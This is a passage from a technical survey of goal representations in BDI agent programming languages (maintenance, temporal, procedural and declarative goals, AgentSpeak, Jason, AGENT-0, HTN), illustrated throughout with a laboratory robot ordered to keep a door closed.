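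| Part | Role | For the door |
|---|---|---|
| C | the condition to maintain | door closed |
| π | the prediction mechanism | a forecast of whether somebody is about to open the door |
| R | the recovery goal, for when the agent believes that C is false | get the door closed |
| P | the preventive goal, for when C is true but π predicts that it will become false | make sure the door will stay closed |
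| S | the success condition, which ends the goal | it is morning |
| F | the failure condition, which also ends the goal | the hinge is broken |

Thangarajah and colleagues insist that R and P be achievement goals. Harland, Thangarajah and Yorke-Smith (2022), in *Quantifying the Progress of Goals in Intelligent Agents*, spell them out in the form achieve(context, success condition, failure condition), where the context is what the agent must believe for the goal to apply. With C as the condition, and with failure conditions F_R and F_P that the designer chooses, they are:

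- R = achieve(¬C, C, F_R)
- P = achieve(C ∧ π(¬C), π(C), F_P)

Most of the time the maintenance goal is in the Monitoring state, where the agent only checks C and the prediction. If C is violated, or predicted to be, the goal becomes active and the agent adopts R or P. If this fails, the agent tries again. Once C is true and no violation is predicted, the goal returns to Monitoring. If the agent suspends the whole maintenance goal, it stops checking C and abandons any R or P in progress.

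So a robot ordered to keep the door closed monitors the door and, whenever the door is open, takes on the goal of getting it closed. The robot chooses how to achieve each of these goals, just as it would with a single achievement goal.

#### What the robot can predict

Harland and colleagues leave π to the designer. They suggest π could check the agent's current plans for steps that would violate a maintenance goal, but warn that any such lookahead will have a limited horizon and will not be fully reliable.

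With lookahead, the robot checks its plan before acting and finds that the step "cut the power" would stop the freezer. Harland and colleagues consider it rational for an agent in such a case to suspend or abort an achievement goal rather than knowingly let the condition fail. Here the robot does not have to give up on the door, because it can clear the path and push.

The same check is useless for keeping the door closed, because none of the robot's actions opens it. Staff might open it, so π has to forecast what people will do, perhaps using a sensor that detects someone walking towards the door. When π forecasts that the door will be opened, P requires the robot to reach a state in which the forecast is "door closed". Locking the door is the only action in the table that keeps it closed.

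The reactive robot closes the door after every technician, so the door is open briefly each time. The proactive robot sees the first technician coming and locks the door, which then stays closed for good because the table has no action for unlocking it. This keeps the condition true more consistently, but it also shuts everyone out. The condition "door closed" doesn't specify whether the technician wanted people to still be able to use the door.

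#### The case for prediction

Prediction makes most sense when a violation would leave the agent unable to repair it. In an example from Thangarajah and colleagues, three robots search for survivors of an air crash and have to return to base to recharge. One robot has 30 minutes of battery left and predicts that it will need at least 15 minutes to reach the place where it must resume searching, so it recharges first. If the trip back took as long, the robot would have no power left for searching, and if it ran out of power on the way, it couldn't carry out a recovery goal. Thangarajah and colleagues ran this scenario on a prototype, which shows that the design works but not how much prediction improves on repair.

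Tech Briefs reports a similar change in a system that checks plans during execution. Earlier versions responded to goal violations when they occurred. A later version predicts them, so operators or an automatic response can intervene while the most options remain. The developers applied this version to battery energy on a lunar rover.

*CAMP-BDI*, a University of Edinburgh thesis, describes agents that look for threats to the steps of their plans and revise the plans before they fail. It compares them directly with an equivalent reactive system in a simulated logistics domain, under several patterns of disturbance. Anticipation had a clear benefit where failure risked debilitating consequences. The result bears only indirectly on maintenance goals, since these agents maintain the viability of a plan rather than a condition in the world. It does fit the two laboratory cases, because one push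 closes an open door but the harm from a stopped freezer cannot be undone.

Yadav and Sardina say that almost all BDI platforms, including Jadex, JACK and Jason, support only reactive maintenance. They see this as a compromise between what a language can express and what a computer can handle.

### When the order ends

M(φ) has no end, so the robot can never report that it has finished, and it keeps closing the door after the technician has stopped caring. Most orders of this kind have a limit, stated or implied, such as "until morning" or "until I tell you otherwise".

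Van Riemsdijk and colleagues add an end condition ψ by changing the rules:

g({⟨ψ, drop⟩, ⟨ψ, activate⟩}, {⟨φ ∧ ¬ψ, suspend⟩, ⟨¬φ, activate⟩, ⟨ψ, activate⟩, ⟨ψ, drop⟩})

The drop rule is in both sets, so the robot stops when ψ becomes true, even halfway through a repair. The rule that activates the goal when ψ holds is needed because an agent can drop only active goals. If the door is closed when morning comes, the goal is suspended, so the robot has to activate it before dropping it.

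The formula they give for this goal is (□(¬φ → ◇φ)) U ψ. Taken literally, it never ends the duty unless ψ is true at the outset. The box covers every later state, including those after ψ, so whenever the door is open, it must eventually close again, even after ψ has held. The rules express "until morning" more accurately than the formula does.

In maintain(C, π, R, P, S, F), S and F both specify when the goal ends. Harland and colleagues point out that "success" has an unusual meaning here, namely that the purpose of the goal has passed, not that the agent has accomplished something. If the technician is to be able to withdraw the order, the programmer has to include withdrawal in S or F.

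In *Estimating the Progress of Maintenance Goals*, Thangarajah, Harland and Yorke-Smith (2015) work through the example of a Mars rover that must keep its battery at 30% or more. Its recovery goal is to stop and recharge, and its preventive goal is to save energy, for example by driving more slowly or giving some scientific targets a lower priority. The end condition is that the rover has explored a certain rock and a canyon.

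With an end condition, the rover can estimate how much longer a maintenance goal will matter, although its measure of progress can fall even when it has done nothing wrong. Once it has explored the rock, one of the two parts of the condition is true, so it counts the goal as 50% complete. It has already had to recharge once with half its targets left, so it may decide to slow down. Then it finds four priority targets in the canyon. The end condition now has five parts, of which one is true, and the estimate falls to 20%.

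The choice of end condition matters more when the agent can bring it about, as a robot can with a written log but not with morning. "Keep the door closed until the log is written" sounds like an order for the whole shift, but the robot could end its duty at once by writing the log. Under the rules above, the robot only checks ψ and does not plan for it, so this would happen only if another goal led it to write the log. A planner that works from the formula closed U log written does have a reason to write the log, because "until" requires the second condition to come true at some point.

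Dropping the goal ends the robot's efforts but does not undo their effects. If the order was to keep the door closed until morning, a reactive robot stops closing it at daybreak, and the staff can then leave it open. A proactive robot that locked the door during the night also drops its goal at daybreak, but the door stays locked. To undo a preventive measure when the order ends, the robot needs a way to reverse it and a goal of doing so.

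### Conditions for part of a run

"Until morning" limits a condition to the first part of a run. Other orders apply to a later stretch, or to several. Dastani, van Riemsdijk and Winikoff (2011) set out five patterns in *Rich Goal Types in Agent Programming*, having sketched them earlier in *A unified interaction-aware goal framework*. In each pattern, φ must be true in every state of the stretch, and τ and τ′ mark where a stretch begins or ends.

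| Pattern | Where φ has to hold | An order about the door |
|---|---|---|
| □φ | everywhere | keep it closed |
| φ U τ | from the start until τ | keep it closed until morning |
| ◇(τ ∧ □φ) | from some state with τ onwards | from some night on, keep it closed for good |
| ◇(τ ∧ (φ U τ′)) | from some state with τ until τ′ | keep it closed through one night |
| □(τ → (φ U τ′)) | from every state with τ until τ′ | keep it closed every night until morning |

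Their examples involve a personal assistant program that manages a calendar. Booking a meeting looks like an achievement goal, since the assistant has to get an entry into every participant's diary. But diaries change, and the user wants the participants to remain available, with a new time if a key person drops out. Dastani and colleagues write this goal as

◇(meeting scheduled ∧ (participants available U meeting occurs))

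The second example is an order not to book travel before the budget is approved: (¬travel booked) U budget approved.

#### Reducing the patterns to two basic goals

Planning directly for formulas like these would require extensive changes to existing agent languages, so Dastani and colleagues translate the formulas into two basic goals that several platforms already support. A(φ) is the goal of achieving φ, and M(φ, τ) is the goal of keeping φ true until τ. M(φ, ⊥) has no end, because ⊥ is never true. Temporal formulas are stored separately from basic goals, and a short list of rules for each pattern determines which basic goals the agent adopts and when.

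For □closed, given while the door is open, the translation runs as follows:

1. The robot adopts □closed in a suspended state and adds A(closed).
2. It closes the door and drops A(closed). The belief that the door is closed activates □closed.
3. It drops □closed and adds M(closed, ⊥) in its place.

This makes sense of an order that the bare formula handles badly, because the robot first closes the door and then maintains the condition.

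For the patterns that begin with ◇, the agent first adopts A(φ ∧ τ), so it tries to bring about the trigger as well as the condition. The agent can only wait if the trigger is nightfall, but if the trigger is "log written", it will write the log to start the stretch. Under the last pattern in the table, the agent waits for the trigger without working towards it, much as people do with a conditional order.

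Dastani and colleagues prove that their translation produces runs that satisfy the formulas, assuming that the basic goals work. For M(φ, τ), the assumption is that φ never becomes false between the adoption of the goal and τ. They consider this realistic because other researchers have proposed agents that look ahead and avoid actions that would violate a maintenance goal. But such an agent prevents only violations caused by its own actions. In a laboratory where staff can open the door, the assumption holds only if the robot locks it. Winikoff and colleagues mention a weaker assumption, under which the condition may fail briefly.

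If M(φ, τ) fails, Dastani and colleagues' rules suspend the goal and reactivate it once φ or τ is true. M(φ), by contrast, becomes active when φ is false. So the rules for M(φ, τ) alone don't send the robot back to close the door, and a programmer has to provide the repair some other way.

The meeting example has the same gap. Once the assistant has scheduled the meeting and everyone is available, it drops the temporal goal and keeps only M(participants available, meeting occurs). If a key participant then cancels, the rules suspend this remaining goal, and the assistant no longer has the goal of scheduling a meeting. However, a run in which the assistant negotiates a new time would still satisfy the temporal formula, because the diamond allows the successful stretch to begin later.

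For "Keep the door closed every night", the rules for this pattern add M(closed, morning) when it is night and the door is closed. If night falls while the door is open, the robot adopts no goal and does nothing unless somebody else closes the door. Dastani and colleagues exclude this case from their proof because the formula has already failed and nothing the robot does can make it true. The technician would still want the door closed at five past nine, so encoding her order also requires a reactive goal for the night or an achievement goal that applies at nightfall.

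Late repair has no such value for the travel order, which limits how the assistant may pursue another goal, booking the trip. If the assistant books before the budget is approved, the formula is permanently false, even if the assistant later cancels the tickets. Waiting for a violation and then correcting it works well enough for a door, but here the assistant would already have spent the money without approval.

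## A directive as a procedure to carry out

"Patrol the corridor tonight" is an order to perform an activity. No state of the building shows that the robot has patrolled, so the order is hard to write as a state to reach or preserve. "Clear the path, push the door shut and write the log" can also be read as an order to act, which the robot has obeyed once it has taken the three steps. A programmer who reads it this way writes the steps into the program, and the robot carries them out. Some of the best-known BDI languages treat every goal as a procedure, including goals that look like descriptions of states.

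### The case for writing the steps in advance

The usual reason for giving agents prewritten plans is speed. In *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication in an Agent-Oriented Programming Language*, Vieira, Moreira and colleagues (2011) say that planning from first principles takes a prohibitive amount of computation, and doubt that agents under tight time limits can build their plans while running. Every yes/no feature in a model doubles the number of combinations, so a model with thirty features, instead of the laboratory's five, allows more than a billion. A planner rarely has to examine them all, but its search time is hard to predict. An agent with a plan library only has to compare a new event with the library's triggers and contexts. Khan likewise credits user-written plans with making agent systems practical. Rao and Georgeff (1995) report that many system builders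 similarly thought BDI logics had little practical relevance because computers could not evaluate them efficiently.

A programmer can also read a plan library to find out how the robot might close the door. She looks up the plans with the trigger "door closed". If none of them leads to "cut the power", directly or through a subgoal, the robot won't cut the power in order to close the door. It may still cut the power for another reason, because an agent can work on several intentions at once. For example, another plan might switch off the power at night to save electricity, and reading the door plans won't reveal that. Braubach and Pokahr, in *Representing Long-Term and Interest BDI Goals*, point out that the Procedural Reasoning System (PRS), a 1987 design that many BDI languages follow, assumes that goals never conflict, so the programmer has to make sure they don't.

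When an agent of this kind receives an order for which its library has no plan, it drops the order, whereas a planner would search all the available actions for something that works. Braubach and Pokahr see it as a weakness that a PRS goal exists only while the agent is carrying out plans for it. If the robot finds a broken hinge and has no plan for broken hinges, it loses the goal of closing the door, and the robot won't come back when a technician repairs the hinge an hour later.

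Braubach and Pokahr therefore propose long-term goals, which stay active even when the agent has no plan for achieving them. The agent checks from time to time whether a plan has become available. They also criticize van Riemsdijk and colleagues for defining a goal as something the agent has chosen to put effort into, since an agent that currently has no means of achieving a goal may just wait.

### How AgentSpeak(L) executes a goal

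Rao introduced AgentSpeak(L) in 1996 as a compact language with the essential features of PRS. A program consists of initial beliefs and a set of plans. Three plans are enough to encode "clear the path, push the door shut, write the log":

```
+!see_to_door : true         <- !door_closed; write_log.
+!door_closed : path_blocked <- clear_path; push_door.
+!door_closed : path_clear   <- push_door.
```

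Each line gives the trigger, the context after the colon, and the body after the arrow. The sign `+!` marks a new goal, and `!door_closed` inside a body calls for that goal as a subgoal. AgentSpeak programmers call these achievement goals. Under the official definition, which Vieira and colleagues repeat, an agent with such a goal aims to reach a state in which the goal's formula is true.

An intention in AgentSpeak is a stack of plans, with the running plan on top and the plans waiting for it underneath. In each BDI cycle, before executing a step, the interpreter takes one event and finds the *relevant* plans, whose trigger matches the event. From these it keeps the *applicable* ones, whose context follows from the agent's beliefs, and picks one. When there are several candidates, functions supplied by the programmer select the event, the plan and the intention.

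Suppose the order arrives as the event `+!see_to_door` while the path is blocked.

| Cycle | Event | Step executed | Intention afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `+!see_to_door` | `!door_closed` | the first plan waits for the subgoal |
| 2 | `+!door_closed` | `clear_path` | the second plan is on top of the first |
| 3 | none | `push_door` | the second plan is finished, and only the first remains |
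| 4 | none | `write_log` | the first plan is finished, and the intention disappears |

The table leaves out changes of belief, such as "path clear", because none of the three plans responds to them. In cycle 2, both plans for closing the door are relevant, but only the one for a blocked path is applicable.

After the push in cycle 3, the body of the second plan is empty, so the interpreter removes that plan, deletes `!door_closed` from the plan below it, and moves on to the log. It never checks whether the agent believes that the door is closed. If the programmer had written `wave_arm` instead of `push_door`, the interpreter would still have counted the goal as achieved. Renaming the goal `x17` in every trigger and body would not change the robot's behavior either. In GOAL, by contrast, the robot by default keeps its goal until its beliefs entail "door closed".

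So `!door_closed` is a call to a procedure, despite its name. It is more flexible than a call in most programming languages, because several plans can share a trigger and the interpreter chooses among them only when the robot reaches that step. If somebody clears the path before then, the robot only has to push. Vieira and colleagues describe this as invoking plans by their effect and not just by name, but the only link between a plan and its effect is the trigger the programmer chose for it.

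Their formal rules pass each action to the robot's effectors and delete it from the plan without checking whether it worked. The rules omit failure handling for clarity. In practice, interpreters have a failure mechanism, and a programmer can write plans that respond when a goal fails. Such a plan helps if the door jams during the push, but not if the push works and a technician then reopens the door, because nothing in the robot's plan has failed.

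### Related languages and task networks

PRS differs from these rules in one respect. Braubach and Pokahr explain that before starting any plan for a goal, it tests whether the goal's condition already holds and, if so, counts the goal as achieved. A PRS robot told to close a door that is already closed therefore does nothing.

In the first version of 3APL, another agent language from the 1990s, the agent's goals are small programs. The agent executes them step by step and uses rules to replace parts of them when circumstances change. A goal disappears once no steps are left.

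Golog, a language built on a logic of action, lets the programmer leave some choices open. "Either clear the path and push, or cut the power" is a legal program, and the interpreter looks for a sequence of actions that the program allows and the robot can execute from beginning to end. A Golog program can fix every step, or it can consist of "take any action, any number of times, and then check that the door is closed", which turns the interpreter into a planner for the goal "door closed". The programmer can therefore decide how much a procedure restricts the robot's means.

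Hierarchical task network (HTN) planning also searches ahead, but its input is a task to carry out. Erol, Hendler and Nau gave a formal account of it in 1994. An agent can execute a primitive task directly. The planner breaks down each compound task using methods written for that task, and continues until only primitive tasks remain. The solution must be an executable sequence that the methods can generate from the original task, but it doesn't have to end in a goal state as a classical plan does.

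Suppose the task "see to the door" has a single method, "close the door, then write the log", and "close the door" also has a single method, "clear the path, push the door shut". From the starting state, the only solution is to clear the path, push the door shut and write the log. The sequence "cut the power, write the log" also leaves the door closed and the log written, but no method generates it, so it is not a solution. If the door is already closed at the start, the problem has no solution, even though the robot would only have to write the log. To cover that case, the programmer has to add a method for "close the door" that takes zero steps when the door is already closed.

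Erol, Hendler and Nau also proved that HTN planning can express problems that classical planning cannot. Suppose a task has two methods, one that does nothing and one that carries a box out, does the same task again, and carries a box in. These methods generate exactly the sequences in which the robot carries out some number of boxes and then carries in the same number. With finitely many states, no choice of goal states picks out exactly these sequences, because keeping an unlimited count takes unlimited memory. This added expressiveness also means that no algorithm can decide for every HTN problem whether a solution exists, whereas a planner can decide any finite classical problem by searching all its states.

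### Perform goals

Jadex gives orders such as "patrol the corridor" a goal type of their own, the perform goal. When an agent uses a plan library, as van Riemsdijk and colleagues observe, a perform goal is usually just a name for selecting the right recipes. If the recipes under the name g contain the plans π₁, …, πₙ, the goal has succeeded once the agent has executed one of them completely:

done(π₁) ∨ … ∨ done(πₙ)

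They reject a rival definition under which a perform goal succeeds as soon as the agent selects a plan, which would mean that the robot had obeyed before it moved.

To build the goal from their general construct, they assume that the agent records the outcome of each plan. After executing a plan for g from start to finish without an exception, it believes succeeded(g), and otherwise failed(g). It deletes the entry when it makes a new plan for g. The perform goal P is then

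P = g({}, {⟨succeeded(g), drop⟩, ⟨true, activate⟩})

These are the rules of A′(s, f), the achievement goal that lets the agent finish its current plan, with succeeded(g) as the success condition and a failure condition that never holds:

P = A′(succeeded(g), false)

The equation shows that the same mechanism can run both kinds of goal. The robot is as persistent about completing a plan as it would be about closing a door. The only difference is that it tests its own record of what it has done, which can diverge from the condition of the laboratory. Suppose the robot has pushed the door shut, and a technician then fills in the log herself. The robot can't write a log that already has its entry, so it discards the plan. It still hasn't completed a plan, so it has to make another, but every plan in its library ends with writing the log, and the robot can't empty the log. It keeps trying forever,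 even though the path is clear, the door is closed and the log is written. It would have stopped if its goal had been "door closed and log written".

The equation leaves out the content of the order, which is in the recipes stored under the name g. For van Riemsdijk and colleagues, an agent uses the success condition of an ordinary achievement goal both to generate plans and to monitor them. It can use succeeded(g) only to monitor them. Any plan that runs to completion makes succeeded(g) true, so a planner given only that condition could return the one-step plan "clear the path".

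Actions, unlike states, can also be counted. If two technicians each want the door closed, closing it once satisfies both, but if each orders a patrol, they may well want two. Under the rules for P, one completed patrol removes both goals. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues note that a programmer who wants two patrols has to give each goal its own identifier.

### Orders sent from one program to another

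A program that gives orders to another program also has to put either a state or an action in the message. Shoham (1993), in *Agent-oriented programming*, presents AGENT-0, a deliberately simple language in which a request always contains an action. An agent can commit itself only to actions that it can execute directly, and never to a condition that would require planning. A technician's program might send this request at time 1, asking the robot to push the door at time 3:

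`(REQUEST 1 robot (DO 3 push_door))`

The robot's own program consists mainly of rules for accepting requests. Before the robot commits itself, the interpreter also checks that the robot is capable of the action and has not committed itself to refrain from it. Capabilities have conditions, much like the preconditions in the door example, so the robot turns this request down while the path is blocked. To get round this, the sender can make the action conditional:

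`(REQUEST 1 robot (IF (B (3 (clear path))) (DO 3 push_door)))`

The robot now has to push the door at time 3 if it then believes that the path is clear. The full order takes three requests, one for each step, with times 2, 3 and 4. Each request creates a separate commitment. If somebody shuts the door before time 3, the robot skips the push and still writes the log at time 4.

Shoham's main example is an airline agent that confirms a reservation by committing itself to issue a boarding pass an hour before the flight. A passenger, Smith, asks for a pass for the 8:30 flight from San Francisco to New York. He then asks whether the airline has committed itself, learns that it has not, and successfully requests a pass for the 10:00 flight instead. The airline agent has no record that Smith wants to get to New York, so he has to find the second flight himself. In AGENT-0, whoever gives the orders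 does the planning. Shoham says that commitment in his sense reflects no motivation on the agent's part, and he distinguishes deciding to act from deciding to pursue a goal.

In AGENT-0, an agent can also withdraw a request or ask another agent to refrain from an action. A robot that has committed to refrain from cutting the power will not accept a later request to cut it. In 1993 Thomas developed a successor, PLACA, whose agents can plan and send each other requests in the form of goals.

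The messages that Vieira and colleagues define for AgentSpeak, and which programmers use in its interpreter Jason, include both kinds of content:

- *achieve* asks the receiver to intend to reach a state in which a formula is true;
- *unachieve* asks it to drop that intention;
- *tellHow* gives it a plan.

The receiver first applies a programmer-written acceptance test based on the sender, the type of message and its content. For *achieve*, the test would normally check whether the sender has enough power over the receiver, or whether the receiver wants to do the sender a favour.

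If the robot accepts *achieve* with the content `door_closed`, the message becomes the event `+!door_closed`, and the robot handles it like any other procedure call. The sender has described a state, but the robot's response depends on its plan library. One robot may push the door, another may cut the power, and a third may have no plan and do nothing.

The sender can use *tellHow* to supply a procedure, but not to order the receiver to carry it out. To order a robot to close the door by clearing the path and pushing, the sender has to send the plan with *tellHow* and then the goal with *achieve*. If the robot already has another applicable plan with the same trigger, its selection function may still pick that one. The sender can prevent this by giving the new plan a trigger that no other plan has, or by using another message type to ask the robot to delete the other plans.

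The sender also doesn't wait for the result. An AgentSpeak agent that asks a question suspends the intention behind it until the answer arrives, but after sending *achieve* it goes straight on to its next step. If that step is to record that the door is closed, the record may be false when the agent makes it. Vieira and colleagues show how programmers can use the basic messages to track a goal that one agent has delegated to another.

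Earlier definitions of such messages referred to what the sender and receiver believe, want and intend. Vieira and colleagues object that nobody can tell whether an arbitrary piece of software has these attitudes, and so whether it uses the messages correctly. They instead define each message by the changes it makes to an AgentSpeak agent's data. These definitions can be checked, but they formally apply only to AgentSpeak agents.

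### An open door after a finished plan

The main objection to procedures is that the robot can finish its plan with the door open, because a technician may walk through while it is writing the log. If the order was for the activity, nothing has gone wrong. For example, a technician testing the robot's arm wants to see it push, whatever happens to the door afterwards. Some philosophers and linguists hold that imperatives in general call for actions.

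If the programmer wanted the door to be closed, she can end the first plan with a test goal, written `?door_closed`, which succeeds if the formula follows from the agent's beliefs. Otherwise, the interpreter creates an event, and the programmer can provide a plan for that event that pushes the door again. This is the simplest of several repairs that add a success condition to a procedure. The robot tests the condition only once, at the end of the plan, so if a technician opens the door a minute later, it stays open.

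The opposite problem arises when a technician shuts the door while the robot is still dragging the obstacle aside. The robot finishes clearing a path that it no longer needs and then tries to push a closed door. The test in PRS comes too early to prevent this, because the door was open when the plan began. In AgentSpeak, the programmer can break the procedure into smaller subgoals and add a plan for each that does nothing if its result already holds:

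```
+!see_to_door : true         <- !path_clear; !door_closed; write_log.
+!path_clear  : path_blocked <- clear_path.
+!path_clear  : path_clear   <- true.
+!door_closed : door_open    <- push_door.
+!door_closed : door_closed  <- true.
```

The robot still clears the path because it doesn't check the door until it reaches the second subgoal. It then skips the push and writes the log.

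## Goals that join a target state to a set of procedures

A robot whose procedure for closing a door is split into subgoals will still finish clearing a path to the door, even if somebody has already shut it. A robot that stores "door closed" as a goal can stop at any point once the door is shut, but that condition alone does not specify which actions to take.

Winikoff, Padgham and colleagues argued in *Declarative & Procedural Goals in Intelligent Agent Systems* (2002) that a goal needs both a description of the target state and a set of procedures. An agent needs the description to check whether it has reached the goal, whether the goal has become impossible, and whether two of its goals interfere. Without procedures, it has to deliberate at length while its environment keeps changing, and it may adopt goals it has no way of achieving, such as stopping the rain. Having both also separates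 plan failure from goal failure.

### "Achieve s using P, failing if f"

They write such a goal as Goal(s, P, f). Here s and f are the success and failure conditions of an achievement goal, and they must exclude each other. P is a set of recipes, each with a context in which it applies. For the door, s is "door closed", f might be "the hinge is broken", and P might contain three recipes:

- if the path is blocked, clear the path and push the door shut;
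- if the path is clear, push the door shut;
- if the freezer is on, cut the power.

Suppose a programmer added the power-cut recipe for holiday shutdowns, when the freezer is empty.

Winikoff and colleagues compared earlier accounts of goals, including Rao and Georgeff's theory and the GOAL language, and settled on five properties that a rational agent's goals should have:

- *Persistent*: the agent drops a goal only if it has succeeded or if there is another good reason to drop it.
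- *Unachieved*: the agent drops the goal as soon as s is true, even halfway through a plan. If s is true at the outset, it does nothing.
- *Possible*: the agent drops the goal as failed when f becomes true. By default f describes circumstances that make the goal impossible.
- *Consistent*: the agent does not pursue conflicting goals at the same time, and resolves a conflict in favour of the more important goal.
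- *Known*: the agent has a record of its goals, which it needs in order to compare them.

Persistence and the two rules for dropping a goal determine how the agent executes it. Starting in a state S, the agent proceeds as follows:

1. If s or f is true in S, it does nothing, and the goal has succeeded or failed.
2. Otherwise it runs P while watching s and f. If either becomes true, it abandons the rest of the plan, and the goal is over.
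3. If P ends in a state S′ where both are still false, it goes back to step 1, with S′ in place of S.

A run for the goal therefore ends when, and only when, s or f becomes true. At step 3, the agent returns to the beginning whether it completed its plan or got stuck.

#### The hungry cat

Winikoff and colleagues illustrate the rule with a hungry cat. Its goal is Goal(atfood, findfood, nofood), where findfood is a set of plans for locating food and getting to it. The success condition atfood is ∃X (foodat(X) ∧ location(X)), which means the cat is at a place with food. The failure condition nofood is ¬∃X foodat(X), which means there is no food anywhere.

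The cat knows there is food on the table and plans to jump onto a chair and then to the table. Once it reaches the chair, a person moves the chair out of range of the table. The plan has failed, but s and f are both false, so the cat makes a new plan to jump up to a shelf, walk along it and jump down to the table. It happens to find food on the shelf, which makes s true, so it abandons the rest of its plan and eats there. An agent with only the procedure would have carried on to the table.

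In another version, the person leaves the chair alone and moves the food. The cat completes its original plan and finds an empty table. An AgentSpeak interpreter would count the goal as achieved, because every step worked. But s is still false, so under the execution rule the cat has to keep trying.

Whether it does so depends on how the program interprets f. Many agent programs treat anything missing from the belief store as false. A cat that has just found the table empty may have no belief about where the food is. Such a program would then treat "there is no food anywhere" as true, and the cat would give up even if the food were on the next table. To make the cat search, the designer needs a failure condition that distinguishes knowing that there is no food from not knowing where it is.

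#### What the robot can now do

Goal(s, P, f) lets the robot combine its existing actions in new sequences. The robot can carry out any chain of recipes from P, running each one until it ends or gets stuck, and it stops the last one as soon as s or f is true.

Suppose the robot clears the path, but somebody parks a trolley in front of the door before the robot can push the door. When an agent of this kind picks a recipe, it keeps the others as fallbacks and returns to the first only if none of them applies. So the robot doesn't run the same recipe again and move the trolley, though that is the obvious response. The recipe that only pushes doesn't apply because the path is blocked, but the power-cut recipe does. The robot ends up clearing the path and then cutting the power, a sequence that appears in no recipe and that nobody intended for an ordinary working day.

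A programmer can also use the construct as one step of a longer plan, for example "Goal(door closed, P, hinge broken), then write the log". If a technician shuts the door while the robot is clearing the path, the robot stops clearing and writes the log. If the hinge breaks, the goal fails, and the robot doesn't write the log unless another plan provides for it.

To check whether goals are consistent, Winikoff and colleagues calculate two sets of subgoals for each goal. The necessary subgoals occur in every recipe for the goal, and the possible subgoals occur in at least one. Two goals are safe to pursue together if none of their possible subgoals conflict, and they are certain to conflict if some of their necessary subgoals do. Otherwise, the agent has to choose recipes that fit together. Checking resources also requires adding up what the subgoals need. With 50 units of energy available,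 a goal that needs 20 is compatible with either of two subgoals that need 25 each, but not with both.

The consistency check compares the success and failure conditions of goals, and a plain action adds neither. If the robot also has the goal of freezing some samples, the check finds no conflict with "door closed", even though one recipe for closing the door cuts the power and stops the freezer. To expose the conflict, the programmer would have to make the power cut a subgoal with its own condition, "power off".

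### Plan patterns in AgentSpeak

Four years later, Hübner, Bordini and Wooldridge, in *Programming Declarative Goals Using Plan Patterns*, obtained much of this behaviour from ordinary AgentSpeak plans. They wrote templates, and a preprocessor for the Jason interpreter applies these to recipes that the programmer supplies. Their basic template turns the two recipes for pushing the door into this program:

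```
+!door_closed : door_closed  <- true.
+!door_closed : path_blocked <- clear_path; push_door; ?door_closed.
+!door_closed : path_clear   <- push_door; ?door_closed.
+door_closed  : true         <- .dropGoal(door_closed, true).
```

The first line handles the case where the door is already closed. The tests at the end of the next two lines make a plan fail if the robot has taken every step and still believes the door is open. The last line responds to the new belief "door closed", whoever shut the door. It ends the goal as a success, and the robot goes on to the step that follows the goal. So if a technician shuts the door early, the robot leaves the obstacle where it is.

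With this template alone, the robot gives up when a plan fails. Further lines change how committed it is:

```
-!door_closed   : true <- !door_closed.
+!door_closed   : true <- !door_closed.
+hinge_broken   : true <- .dropGoal(door_closed, false).
-order_in_force : true <- .dropGoal(door_closed, true).
```

In Jason, `-!` marks the failure of a plan, which happens when no plan applies, a test is false or an action fails. The first line responds by trying the goal again. The next keeps the goal active when no other plan applies, so together they produce blind commitment. The line about the hinge makes the robot single-minded, and the line about the order lets it stop when the technician withdraws her request. With all four lines, the robot is open-minded in Rao and Georgeff's sense.

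Hübner and colleagues see failure handling partly as a chance to clean up. A logic program can return to an earlier choice with nothing to undo, but a robot has already changed its surroundings and may need to take further actions to restore them. They also warn that an agent may choose the same failing plan repeatedly. One of their templates therefore allows each plan only once until the agent achieves the goal, but the agent may then run out of plans and drop the goal. They describe Jason's failure handling informally, and Bordini and Hübner later gave it a formal semantics.

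The line about the withdrawn order ends the goal with `true`, which means success, so the plan that called for the goal continues. If the next step is to write the log, the robot writes it while the door is still open. To stop the rest of the plan as well, the programmer has to use `false`.

Hübner and colleagues use the same device to encode an activity. Their museum robot has the goal "patrol", with "night" as the reason for it. Nothing adds "patrol" to the robot's beliefs, so the robot can't achieve the goal. It wanders the museum until night ends and the reason no longer holds, pausing whenever its battery needs charging.

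A programmer can encode a maintenance goal by having the agent start with the belief that the condition holds, and adding a plan that restores the condition whenever that belief is deleted. Suppose a robot must keep a laboratory door closed, but the door is open when it starts. The robot's initial belief is false, so it deletes the belief as soon as it perceives the open door, and the deletion triggers the plan to close it.

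All these templates rearrange plans that a programmer has written. A robot whose recipes never mention the power supply still won't cut the power.

### Recipes that belong to a larger goal

If the library does contain the power-cut recipe, every recipe with the trigger "door closed" is a candidate whenever that goal comes up. The robot may then cut the power in response to an ordinary order, although the programmer wrote the recipe for holidays. She could add a context such as "holiday" to the recipe, but she would have to think to do this for every recipe that suits only some purposes.

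In 2020, Bordini and colleagues published a design in which a plan can contain other plans. The programmer can put the power-cut recipe inside the plan for "shut down the laboratory", and the robot will consider it only while pursuing that goal. When the robot needs a plan for a subgoal, it searches the plans it is already carrying out, including the recipes inside them, and the top level of the library. The robot therefore has fewer sequences to choose from when it carries out an ordinary order, but it can still use the recipe when it shuts down the laboratory.

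Their plans also have an optional *goal condition*, which works much like s. The interpreter checks these conditions first in every cycle. It starts with the goal at the bottom of each intention, because ending that goal also removes the subgoals above it.

Reactions belong inside plans too. Each applies only while the plan that contains it is running, so the agent has a record of which goal the reaction serves.

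Bordini and colleagues tested the design on the contract net protocol, in which one agent announces a task, collects bids and awards a contract. Their announcing agent ran many negotiations at once with eleven bidders, waiting in each until all had answered or four seconds had passed. Running time grew linearly with the number of negotiations, and the extended version of Jason was faster than the standard one.

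The two Jason programs differed in more than where their plans were placed. The standard program spent time considering bids before it had finished announcing the task, and it had to search its intentions to avoid awarding the same contract twice. A second comparison, on an interpreter called ASTRA, is more informative because the programs were virtually identical apart from the nesting. The extended version was again faster. Both comparisons used the same protocol, and Bordini and colleagues acknowledge that the gain in Jason may be specific to that protocol. They consider the clearer link between goals and reactions more important than speed.

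### Looking ahead within the library

Nesting restricts which recipes a robot considers, but the robot still starts a recipe without working out what will result. Sardina, de Silva and Padgham (2006), in *Hierarchical Planning in BDI Agent Programming Languages*, addressed this with CANPLAN, which extends the language in which Winikoff and colleagues had defined Goal(s, P, f). It adds the construct Plan(P). Before each step of P, the agent uses its action descriptions to check whether it could still complete P after that step, and takes the step only if it could.

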